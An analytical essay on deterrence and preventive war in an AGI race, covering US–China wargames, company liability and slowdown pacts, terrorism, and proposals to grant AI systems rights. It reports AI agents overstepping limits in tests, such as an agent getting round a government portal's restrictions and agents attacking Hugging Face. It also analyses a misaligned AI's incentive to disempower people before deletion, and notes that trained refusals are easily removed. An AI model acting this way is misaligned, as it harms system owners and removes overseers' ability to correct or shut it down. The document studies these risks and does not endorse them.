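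Burdette and Demelash think that a preventive war is more likely to begin as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Most discussion of sabotage assumes that the trailing state attacks the leader. But a state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do, and may be able to use it to attack more effectively. Suppose such a state has 90 per cent of the world's influence and would fall to 50 per cent if its rival also built AGI. It stands to lose 40 points, as the rival did in the first example. If its attack has an 80 per cent chance of success and would itself use up only 10 points of influence, the state attacks when *p* is above 31 per cent.

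The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when China was close to its first test. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the programme, but he showed no interest. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack, which might only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb in October.

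In the framework's terms, American officials expected only a small shift in power, because the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons and China would have had a handful. They also expected an attack to bring a temporary benefit and serious downsides. Leaders who believed what AI companies say about superintelligence would expect the second state to build it to matter more than a nuclear-armed China would have, and the first to be a greater threat to other states.

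The shift in power is much harder to estimate for AI than it was for China's bomb. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments might therefore go to war because each thinks it has a good chance of winning. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of nuclear proliferation, finds that uncertainty may make the pressure to attack especially strong. It may also discourage leaders from taking a great risk to avoid a danger when they don't know how large or close it is.

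Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, while keeping them ignorant would leave them unprepared. The dilemma is real, but an honest adviser who tells leaders that a superintelligence might dominate their rivals would also tell them that it might escape its builder. That risk gives them a reason to want joint restraint.

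One remedy is to make attacks less likely to succeed. Clark quotes a recommendation, similar to Mazarr's, to disperse, harden and duplicate data centres. In the example, the rival has no reason to attack at any value of *p* once its chance of success falls below 37.5 per cent. But building these defences could provoke an attack, because a rival already tempted to attack would have to do so before the defences were finished.

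### The same briefing, different advice

RAND has tested how American officials and experts might react to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which players acted as senior national security officials and had to recommend a course of action to the president.

The players first learned from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI. The players had to judge whether each claim was true and how much it mattered.

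The players' recommendations depended largely on what they already believed about AI. Those who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider measures that might destabilise relations with China. They also wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

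All the players faced the same scenario, so their disagreement supports the view that beliefs decide whether a state attacks. In the example, a player who put *p* at 60 per cent would wait, while one who put it at 90 per cent would attack. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a durable advantage, and such an assessment could be more useful than another satellite.

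The exercises provide limited evidence about war. The results describe discussions and do not measure how often players chose each option. Because the players were advising an American president, the results give an idea of how Americans might respond to a Chinese programme, but are much weaker evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond to an American one.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

A government may also be mistaken about what has already happened. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal test of its abilities. When the portal denied it some information, the agent got around the restrictions. It read public and non-public files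 and wrote files to an internal server. The government believes that the agent did not see anyone's personal information.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. It waited 30 days before emailing the responsible Australian agency at a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, after complaining to Sam Altman. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* describes the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents got into outside systems.

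Australia is an American ally, and it learned of the intrusion from the company that had caused it. If the agent had instead entered a Chinese military network, and Chinese investigators had found it in June and traced it to the United States, the American government would have denied ordering an attack. The denial would have been true, but neither the government nor OpenAI could have explained what had happened, because OpenAI did not yet know.

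Chinese officials might not have cared much about the difference between a company and its government. Google's London-based subsidiary DeepMind built AlphaGo, a system that defeated the best human players of the board game Go. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated its success as evidence of American state power.

An intrusion that nobody ordered could matter even if nobody mistook it for the start of a war. In the example, raising a rival's estimate of *p* from 70 to 80 per cent would be enough. The columnist Cory Alpert argued in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the Australian incident had raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts without a political decision.

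Another RAND exercise suggests that much would depend on finding out who was responsible for an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, with 50 participants, 17 of whom were current or former government principals or staff. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own and spreading through computer networks around the world.

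If China had launched the attack, the players would regard it as an act of war and want to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the United States might need a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped human control, the players would want to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. They noted that they couldn't do all of these things. Mobilising against China would make it very difficult to get China's help. While they waited to learn who or what was responsible, the possibility of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action.

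Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of essential infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues also report a demand for much faster ways of tracing an attack and establishing whether it was intentional, a question OpenAI could not have answered for 54 days.

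Misattribution is especially dangerous in this case because it leads governments to treat each other as attackers when they have the most reason to cooperate. The first visible effects of a loss of control may look like an attack by a rival. Rendall and colleagues add that a secret cyberattack could leave a state weaker than it realizes, so it might enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided.

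AI can also mislead a government about what its rival is doing. In September 2026 CNN reported that, during the war with Iran that spring, American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

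Four people told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. One anonymous source said it "almost started a war", though a boarding might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic crisis. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

This was a human error made with the help of AI. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complains that it received far less attention than the laboratories' runaway agents, and he is right that it came closer to a clash between nuclear powers. The incident bears directly on preventive attack because the chatbot's mistake concerned a weapons programme. An analyst looking for a forbidden AI project would sift the same kinds of evidence, such as shipping records and intercepts, and might well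 use the same tools. Officials caught the error because someone checked before the boarding began. The Two Moonshots players who wanted to bypass normal procedures would have had less opportunity to catch such an error.

### Promising not to use an advantage

Better information can correct mistakes like these, but solving the commitment problem requires the leading state to make a believable promise. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They use "trampling" to mean using AI to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" to mean a policy of not doing so even if it became easy. They think restraint is in America's own interest, since a preventive war against a major power would be terrible for the United States even if it won. Restraint also has a precedent, because American planners sometimes chose nuclear forces that would keep the Cold War stable over forces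 that would be better at winning a nuclear war.

Two difficulties affect every kind of promise. The first, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift problem", is that penalties and incentives that seem large today may look trivial to a state that has become far more powerful. The second, the "type shift problem", is that intentions change. A president who sincerely wants to leave China alone may be succeeded by one who doesn't, or may become more ambitious on finding that domination is possible.

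Patell and Guest doubt that any of their measures would prevent an attack if China were certain that the United States was about to become dominant and wanted to crush it. But China would probably doubt whether AI can make a state dominant, whether the United States will succeed in building such a system, and whether it would use the system to destroy its rivals. In the example, *p* is the product of the probabilities China assigns to these three things. If each is 90 per cent, *p* is about 73 per cent and China does not attack.

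If China puts each of the three probabilities at 95 per cent, *p* is 86 per cent and it attacks. The United States can prevent that attack by lowering China's estimate of the third probability from 95 to 83 per cent, which brings *p* below the threshold of 75 per cent. A promise that China mostly disbelieves could therefore be enough.

This encouraging result depends on how bad China expects American dominance to be. If China feared for its survival, and so expected to lose 200 instead of 40, it would attack whenever *p* was above 15 per cent, and the United States would have to reduce the third probability to less than 17 per cent. Assurance therefore works less well for states that fear being destroyed, which are the most likely to attack, than for states that fear losing influence.

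The promise may not have to last for ever. Patell and Guest observe that a rival might expect to catch up eventually, in which case it needs to trust the leader only until then.

### Signals that cost something

Anyone can claim to be peaceful, so private assurances from diplomats carry little weight. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy is still useful, partly because repeated contact gives a rival fresh evidence if a state's intentions begin to change. A state can be more convincing by doing something that would harm its interests if its intentions were bad. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of these costly signals by when the state bears the loss and whether the loss depends on its later behaviour.

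| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI systems obey limits |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | A continuing budget for the same work |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the payment by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds as a deposit |

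Sunk and instalment costs are the weakest signals of restraint. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 30 units. A restrained American government would pay up to 30 to avoid it. An aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the same war and also keep its chance to gain another 40 by dominating China. Since the aggressive government would spend anything the restrained one would, China cannot tell from the spending which kind of government it faces.

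Tying hands is better in principle because it penalizes only a government that breaks its promise. But the penalty has to exceed what the government would gain by breaking the promise, which is 40 in this example. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if the United States benefits. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, which would matter little to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest expect some penalty to remain, since even a dominant country might prefer being admired to being feared, but they don't think it would be large enough.

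They find reducible costs more promising. The United States could place valuable assets in escrow with an independent third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If it got the assets back on a fixed date, however, it could wait until then to attack. They suggest using AI chips, which could stay permanently in a country that the United States does not control while American companies used them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone.

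The deposit would also have to be large enough. A deposit worth 10 per cent of the American economy would be worth only 1 per cent if AI made the economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest mention historical artefacts as something that AI could not make more plentiful, but a government would probably not give up world domination to recover them. A state powerful enough to defeat China might also be powerful enough to recover the chips it had deposited. It would at least have to attack China and the host at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw the first attack.

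### Making the attack impossible

A state could try to make domination impossible rather than less attractive. Patell and Guest call such measures "foreclosure guarantees". The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate a rival, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build systems that have these abilities but always refuse to use them for that purpose, whoever gives the order. A rival that was sure of either would no longer need to fear that those systems would be used to dominate it.

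Developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse prohibited requests, and users often find ways around the limits. Even if the limits worked, China would have to verify them. Anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply remove its trained refusals, so inspecting the model once would not be enough. China would also have to be confident that there were no secret systems without such limits, which might require tracking most of the computing power in the United States.

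Useful research is another problem, because an AI system that never designs a weapon may still make discoveries in physics or biology that people can turn into one. Preventing this would mean giving up much of the benefit of advanced AI. The system might also help build a successor without the same limits. A developer could try to make every generation pass its limits on to the next, but people would then be unable to correct a system whose goals had turned out to be wrong. A guarantee strong enough to reassure China might therefore increase the risk of losing control of AI.

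Rendall and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, that AGI itself might enable countries to make binding commitments. But the leading state needs to reassure its rivals before it has AGI, so it could not use AGI to make those commitments.

Patell and Guest also consider weapons that could fire only in response to aggression, an idea they take from the engineer Eric Drexler. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised firing, but these constrain individuals rather than the government. A stranger proposal is a system that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike. It would resemble a small Doomsday Machine that a state aims at itself, and a false alarm could also set it off. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

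### Rules for machines and officials

More modest measures could begin soon. AI companies publish model specifications, which describe how their systems should behave, and train the systems to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest that these specifications include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. The government could adopt the same rule for its own systems, audit any version that lacks the rule, and require a public process for changing it.

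A rule like this would signal American intentions but wouldn't guarantee how the system behaves. Training doesn't always produce the behaviour that a specification describes, and a government that controls the system can change the specification. A change made through a public process would warn other countries that American intentions might be changing too. But a government in a hurry could make the change secretly, so the warning would become less reliable as the danger grew.

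The United States could also make it harder for one person to order an attack. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, nuclear or not. This requirement would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week, and an attack by AI systems might meet neither condition. Covert action is a larger gap, since presidents can restrict what they tell Congress about it and can sometimes delay telling the full intelligence committees almost indefinitely.

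The most secret weapons programmes have similar exceptions. The defence secretary can limit knowledge of some of them to a few members of Congress and their staff, and Patell and Guest propose ending this exception for weapons developed with AI. They also suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Such appointments are easy to reverse, and even an excellent record doesn't show how an official would act with overwhelming power.

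Congressional control has a poor record of restraining military action. The Trump administration maintained that it did not need approval from Congress to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and some members disagreed but could not stop the attack, as Chinese leaders will have noticed. New rules about AI weapons might also alarm those leaders, because a government that suddenly regulates a weapon may be close to having it. Patell and Guest accept that risk and think the benefits probably outweigh it. They hope that several weak measures together might reassure a rival even if none could alone, which is plausible if the rival needs only modest reassurance.

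Their definition of restraint would allow a dominant United States to bomb Chinese data centres to keep its monopoly on AGI, as long as it didn't threaten China's survival. The United States could therefore start the kind of war that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely than other kinds and still claim to have kept its word. To rule that out, it would have to promise to let China build AGI too. China would then have less reason to attack first, but the United States would give up the monopoly that many advocates of racing want it to win.

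## Threats against companies, terrorists and AI systems

Punishment should deter companies better than states, at least while the harm is small enough for a company to pay for. Private companies, which build most advanced AI systems, answer to courts. A government can fine a company without risking a war, and the company knows that the government can collect. A dominant state's promises are hard to believe because no court can enforce them.

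### Liability

Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it. In Tan's model of the race to deploy AGI, the disaster drops out of the decision because leader and follower suffer it equally. A payment that only the leader owes does not drop out. If the system escapes, the leader now loses *D* plus a liability *P*, while the follower still loses only *D*. When the winner takes everything, the preemption threshold rises from *I*/π to

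(*I* + (1 − π)*P*) / π.

Tan shows that a liability of 2*D* removes the incentive to deploy too early. Each of the two players loses *D* in a disaster, so a leader who owes 2*D* deploys at the same point as a planner who counts both players' losses. The table uses the earlier numbers: an 80 per cent chance that the system works, a deployment cost of 10 and a loss of 100 for each player in a disaster.

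| Liability if the system escapes | The company deploys once AGI is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 62.5 |

Tan concedes that no company or government could pay twice the cost of global ruin. A company can't lose more than it owns, so if the company in the example owns 50, its threshold stays at 25 whether a court would award 200 or two million. After an existential disaster, there would be no court and nobody to sue. Even a company that could pay might think dominating everyone else was worth the money.

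Liability is suited to disasters after which the courts still function. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A large company could pay for at least part of that damage. Tan argues that punishing survivable failures also discourages fatal ones, because both come from the same fault and a company can't tell beforehand which kind will occur. This is partly right, since better testing should reduce both. But a company that cares only about its financial losses has no reason to take extra precautions against the worst outcomes, because they can't cost it more than bankruptcy.

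Courts could try to charge for those outcomes in advance. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability, which applies even to a careful developer, and punitive damages, which exceed the harm done. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that people survive and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost 10,000 and leave nobody able to sue. The disaster's expected cost is 100, and a court could make the developer bear it by adding 1,000 to the damages for the accident, provided the developer or its insurer could pay the extra 1,000.

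### Penalties before any harm

Tan's own remedy is to require a company to put up money before deploying, either by placing a deposit with an independent custodian or by funding a catastrophe bond. The company would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

Tan's equations don't quite match this scheme, because in them a company pays the penalty only if the system escapes. The difference helps the scheme. When the chance of disaster is one in five, raising the threshold to 62.5 takes a penalty of 200 if it applies only after a disaster, but only 40 if it is guaranteed. If the chance were one in a hundred, the guaranteed penalty could be a hundredth the size of the other. More companies could afford the deposit, and none could avoid losing it through luck.

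A deposit also provides assurance, because a company that earns its certificate gets the money back. Fines for skipping a safety test, the loss of a licence and the prosecution of executives work similarly. Executives can go to prison even if their company is bankrupt.

All of these depend on an honest examiner. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, and has committed Anthropic to this. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An examiner with that much to lose may hesitate to fail its client. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the examiners itself and paying them from a levy on the industry.

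The penalty also has to apply to every serious competitor. If the regulator can't penalize one of two companies, that company's threshold stays at 12.5, and it will deploy long before the other.

### Laboratories that say they want to slow down

Companies might need fewer threats if they could agree to be careful. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test, hundreds of AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI then paused some of its training and slowed its wider development work. On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, citing the incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the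 same day.

OpenAI's pause shows that a company will sometimes slow down alone, at least after an accident of its own, but doing so for long is harder. The RAND game is a rough guide to the problem. Each player earned 60 from mutual restraint, but a player that held back alone got −4, so it should hold back only if it was at least 60 per cent sure that nobody else would accelerate. A laboratory with three rivals, each deciding independently, would need each rival to be about 84 per cent likely to hold back. A supportive post on social media is weak evidence that a rival will do so, especially from Musk, who backed a pause in 2023 and then founded an AI company.

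A binding agreement with inspections would be much better evidence, but it might be illegal. Holland & Knight explain that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, may forbid. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver.

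Six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the four companies agreed to slow development, making the subscriptions less valuable. Huamani's longer version of the report (2026) adds that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their complaint cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case.

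The July statement is awkward for the plaintiffs because it explains why individual restraint is so rare. Their suit may also discourage joint restraint even if it never succeeds. Suppose the expected cost of lawsuits is 8, out of the 60 that each company earns when all hold back. A company must then be 75 per cent sure, rather than 60 per cent, that all its rivals will hold back, so each of its three rivals must be about 91 per cent likely to do so. If the expected cost reaches 16, holding back never pays. A cost that high is plausible because American law lets private plaintiffs recover three times their losses in antitrust cases.

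The plaintiffs still have reason to be suspicious, because a safety agreement can look just like a cartel from outside. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race might preserve its lead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse", and The American Conservative expects heavy regulation to crush new companies. Amodei may be both sincere and self-interested. Government limits on every company would make a private pact unnecessary, and Amodei considers regulation the most effective method because it also binds companies that don't want to cooperate.

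### Terrorists

A company wants to survive and keep its money, but some terrorists care about neither. In the formula for deterrence, *C* is how much the punishment would hurt the actor, and it is close to zero for someone who is ready to die. Blowback that might restrain a government would not deter someone who wants to end the world, because it is part of what they want. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected an apocalyptic war, killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A warning that a weapon might kill everyone would probably not have deterred its leaders.

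Most terrorist groups have more to lose. They may hold territory, want popular support or depend on a friendly government, and their enemies can threaten all of these. But to carry out a threat, a government must know whom to punish. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI did not publicly name its main suspect, a scientist at an American army laboratory, until 2008, and he died before prosecutors could charge him. If the American government had blamed a foreign state in the first weeks, it would have threatened the wrong country.

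AI could make attacks harder to attribute. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of what each customer asked, but it has no such records for a model that people download and run themselves. Knowing which model a terrorist used might therefore reveal only who built it. The builder's government may have had nothing to do with the attack, in which case retaliating against it would be unjust and would deter nobody.

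Punishment also has to deter almost everyone. Suppose 1,000 people would like to start a pandemic and the fear of prison or death stops 99 per cent of them, leaving ten. If only one person in 1,000 has the skill, the chance that at least one of the ten has it is about 1 per cent. If an AI adviser gives the skill to one in ten, the chance rises to 65 per cent.

Deterrence by denial can restrain even people who don't fear punishment, because they don't want to fail. An attempt takes money and time, and may expose a group before it can try anything else. If the group values success at 100 and loses 5 by trying, it should give up once its chance of success falls below 5 per cent. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet when it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993 it harmed nobody, largely because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. The cult went on to use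 nerve gas, but nerve gas isn't contagious, so the change of weapon probably limited deaths.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between states, but turn to denial for terrorists. They would control advanced chips, the weights of powerful models (the numbers a model learns in training), and the help that models give their users.

Governments can license exports of chips and track where they go. This makes it hard for a terrorist group to train a powerful model, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Guarding the weights is therefore more important, since a thief has to copy them only once. Companies can also train models to refuse dangerous requests and check the identity of customers who want help with sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of whether advanced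 models pose biological or cybersecurity risks. The tests need to come before release, because a company can't recall a model that people have downloaded or restore the refusals they have removed.

These controls will also lead models to refuse biologists who have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. The American Conservative suggests that freely available models may be the greatest long-term competition for companies like Anthropic. Restricting these models would protect the companies' profits as well as the public. Denial also depends on the least careful developer, because one capable model on the open internet could undo everyone else's precautions. Even hostile governments therefore share an interest in keeping such models from terrorists.

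### An AI system that expects to be deleted

AI systems themselves might need deterring. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider an AI system that is about as capable as people, can plan, and is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people don't want. The law treats the system as property, so its owner can delete or retrain it at any time. The owner has a strong motive to do so, because a system that shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent.

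The system therefore has a reason to disempower people before its owner deletes it. People can anticipate this, which gives them another reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model the situation with the following payoffs, listing the humans' first. A human "attack" includes shutting down or retraining the system.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
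| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. The exact numbers don't matter, but the result depends on the assumption that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game might instead be Chicken or a Stag Hunt. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

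Threatening to punish the AI would achieve nothing in this game because it already expects the worst people can do to it, like Schelling's man who will be shot whether or not he stops.

The obvious remedy is to promise not to delete the AI. Salib and Goldstein find that this could work, but only narrowly. Suppose the law makes people treat an obedient AI well enough that it gets 1,500 instead of nothing, leaving people with 3,500. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The AI would also know that people could repeal the law whenever it became burdensome.

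### Giving it something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the loser of a war would have no court to go to. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. With enough trade, the game becomes:

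| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

This is a Stag Hunt, so each side should still attack if it expects the other to. The more the trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If it is worth 6,000 to each side, each should trade as long as it thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to attack. If it is worth 10,000, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still dominate AI systems, because giving up that advantage would be a costly signal that people mean to cooperate.

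The calculation assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this holds only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth even 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of them adds up to only 3,000, so attacking is better. With billions of trades a year, the discount from one to the next would be tiny. But a side that thought war was likely soon would discount future trades heavily.

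Owning property would also make an AI punishable, because it would have something to lose. Courts could fine it or bar it from certain business, in proportion to the offence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence. Because a violation may not have caused any harm yet, the penalty would depend on how much power the AI could gain from it. Like Tan's deposit, the penalty would apply while courts still existed to impose it.

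### An AI too strong to deter

A far stronger AI might have nothing to fear or gain from people. Salib and Goldstein accept that no bargain would restrain such a system, and that if the first AI that people consider for rights is that strong, granting or withholding rights will make no difference. But they say an AI would have to be very powerful to be in that position.

A merely powerful AI would still lose something by going to war. In one example, war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40 per cent to each side, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. People could make war more damaging to the AI with an emergency system that crippled the production of advanced chips, whose loss would presumably hurt the AI more than it hurt them. This would be a Doomsday Machine that spared its owners, though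 a false alarm could still do great economic damage.

The AI might also gain from trade even if it were better than people at everything. Suppose that in an hour it can either produce research worth 1,000 or do server maintenance that would take people five hours. If it does the maintenance itself, it gives up 1,000 of research, so it gains by paying people less than 1,000 to do the maintenance instead. Economists call this comparative advantage. The argument fails if the AI has no better use for its time, or if keeping people alive uses energy that the AI values more than their work. Salib and Goldstein answer that a very capable AI might end the energy shortage, for instance by developing fusion power.

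These replies make peace more plausible, but its terms could still be bad for people. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, war would be worth about 98 per cent of all resources to it. Apart from the gains from trade, it would have no reason to leave people more than about 2 per cent. An AI that expected to become stronger would also face the commitment problem, because it could trade peacefully for years and then attack once it no longer needed to trade.

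Salib and Goldstein admit that rights could make such a war worse by giving the AI time and money to prepare. They still favour rights, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without them attacks almost at once, so a delay is an improvement even in the worst case. That argument depends on the prisoner's dilemma it starts from. If people could keep such a system under control without granting it rights, then granting them would give it the means to fight a war that might never have happened.

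## Which policies the reasoning supports and which it undermines

Governments have to choose an AI policy before anyone knows how easily a superintelligence could escape or how completely its owner could dominate everyone else. The main proposals differ largely because they are based on different guesses about those two questions. They also rely on different threats, and some proposals would weaken threats that others depend on.

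### Racing for a lasting lead

In 2024, a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project" so that the United States would reach AGI first. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise said that the United States and its allies must win the AI race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but present the case for it fairly. If someone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a democracy might use it less brutally than a dictatorship would. Researchers may also need very capable systems, both to study and to use as assistants, to learn how to control them, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make the more moderate argument that a lead would give the United States time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations. But a leader gets neither benefit if it never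 slows down to use the time.

A state racing to build advanced AI hopes to become too strong for anyone to resist. Until then, it has to keep its lead and deter rivals from stealing or sabotaging its work, just when they have most to gain from doing so. Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei thinks it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

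The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model, Kimi K3, that almost matched the best American ones. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining American chips illegally. Moonshot either evaded export controls or nearly caught up without breaking them, and neither possibility suggests that an American lead would last.

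Barnett and Scher list seven things an American national project would have to do: stay ahead, keep its models from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, keep control of its systems, turn better AI into real dominance, and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of all seven succeeding would be 21 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 48 per cent. The seven aren't really independent, since a country far ahead would feel less pressure to cut corners, but the project would still need all of them to succeed.

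The case for racing also assumes that China is running the same race as the United States. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing "along other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. If so, an American crash programme might provoke China into joining the race the programme was meant to win.

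### Slowing down at home

Amodei agrees with those who favor racing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he still wants American companies to slow down. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the legislation he outlined on 30 November 2026. Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block unsafe models. A powerful new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor.

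Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety work. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

This plan relies on a government's threats against companies subject to its own laws. Such threats are credible, but they do not apply to Chinese companies. If every wait delayed American laboratories by its full length, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead, and six 60-day waits would use up a 12-month lead. The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

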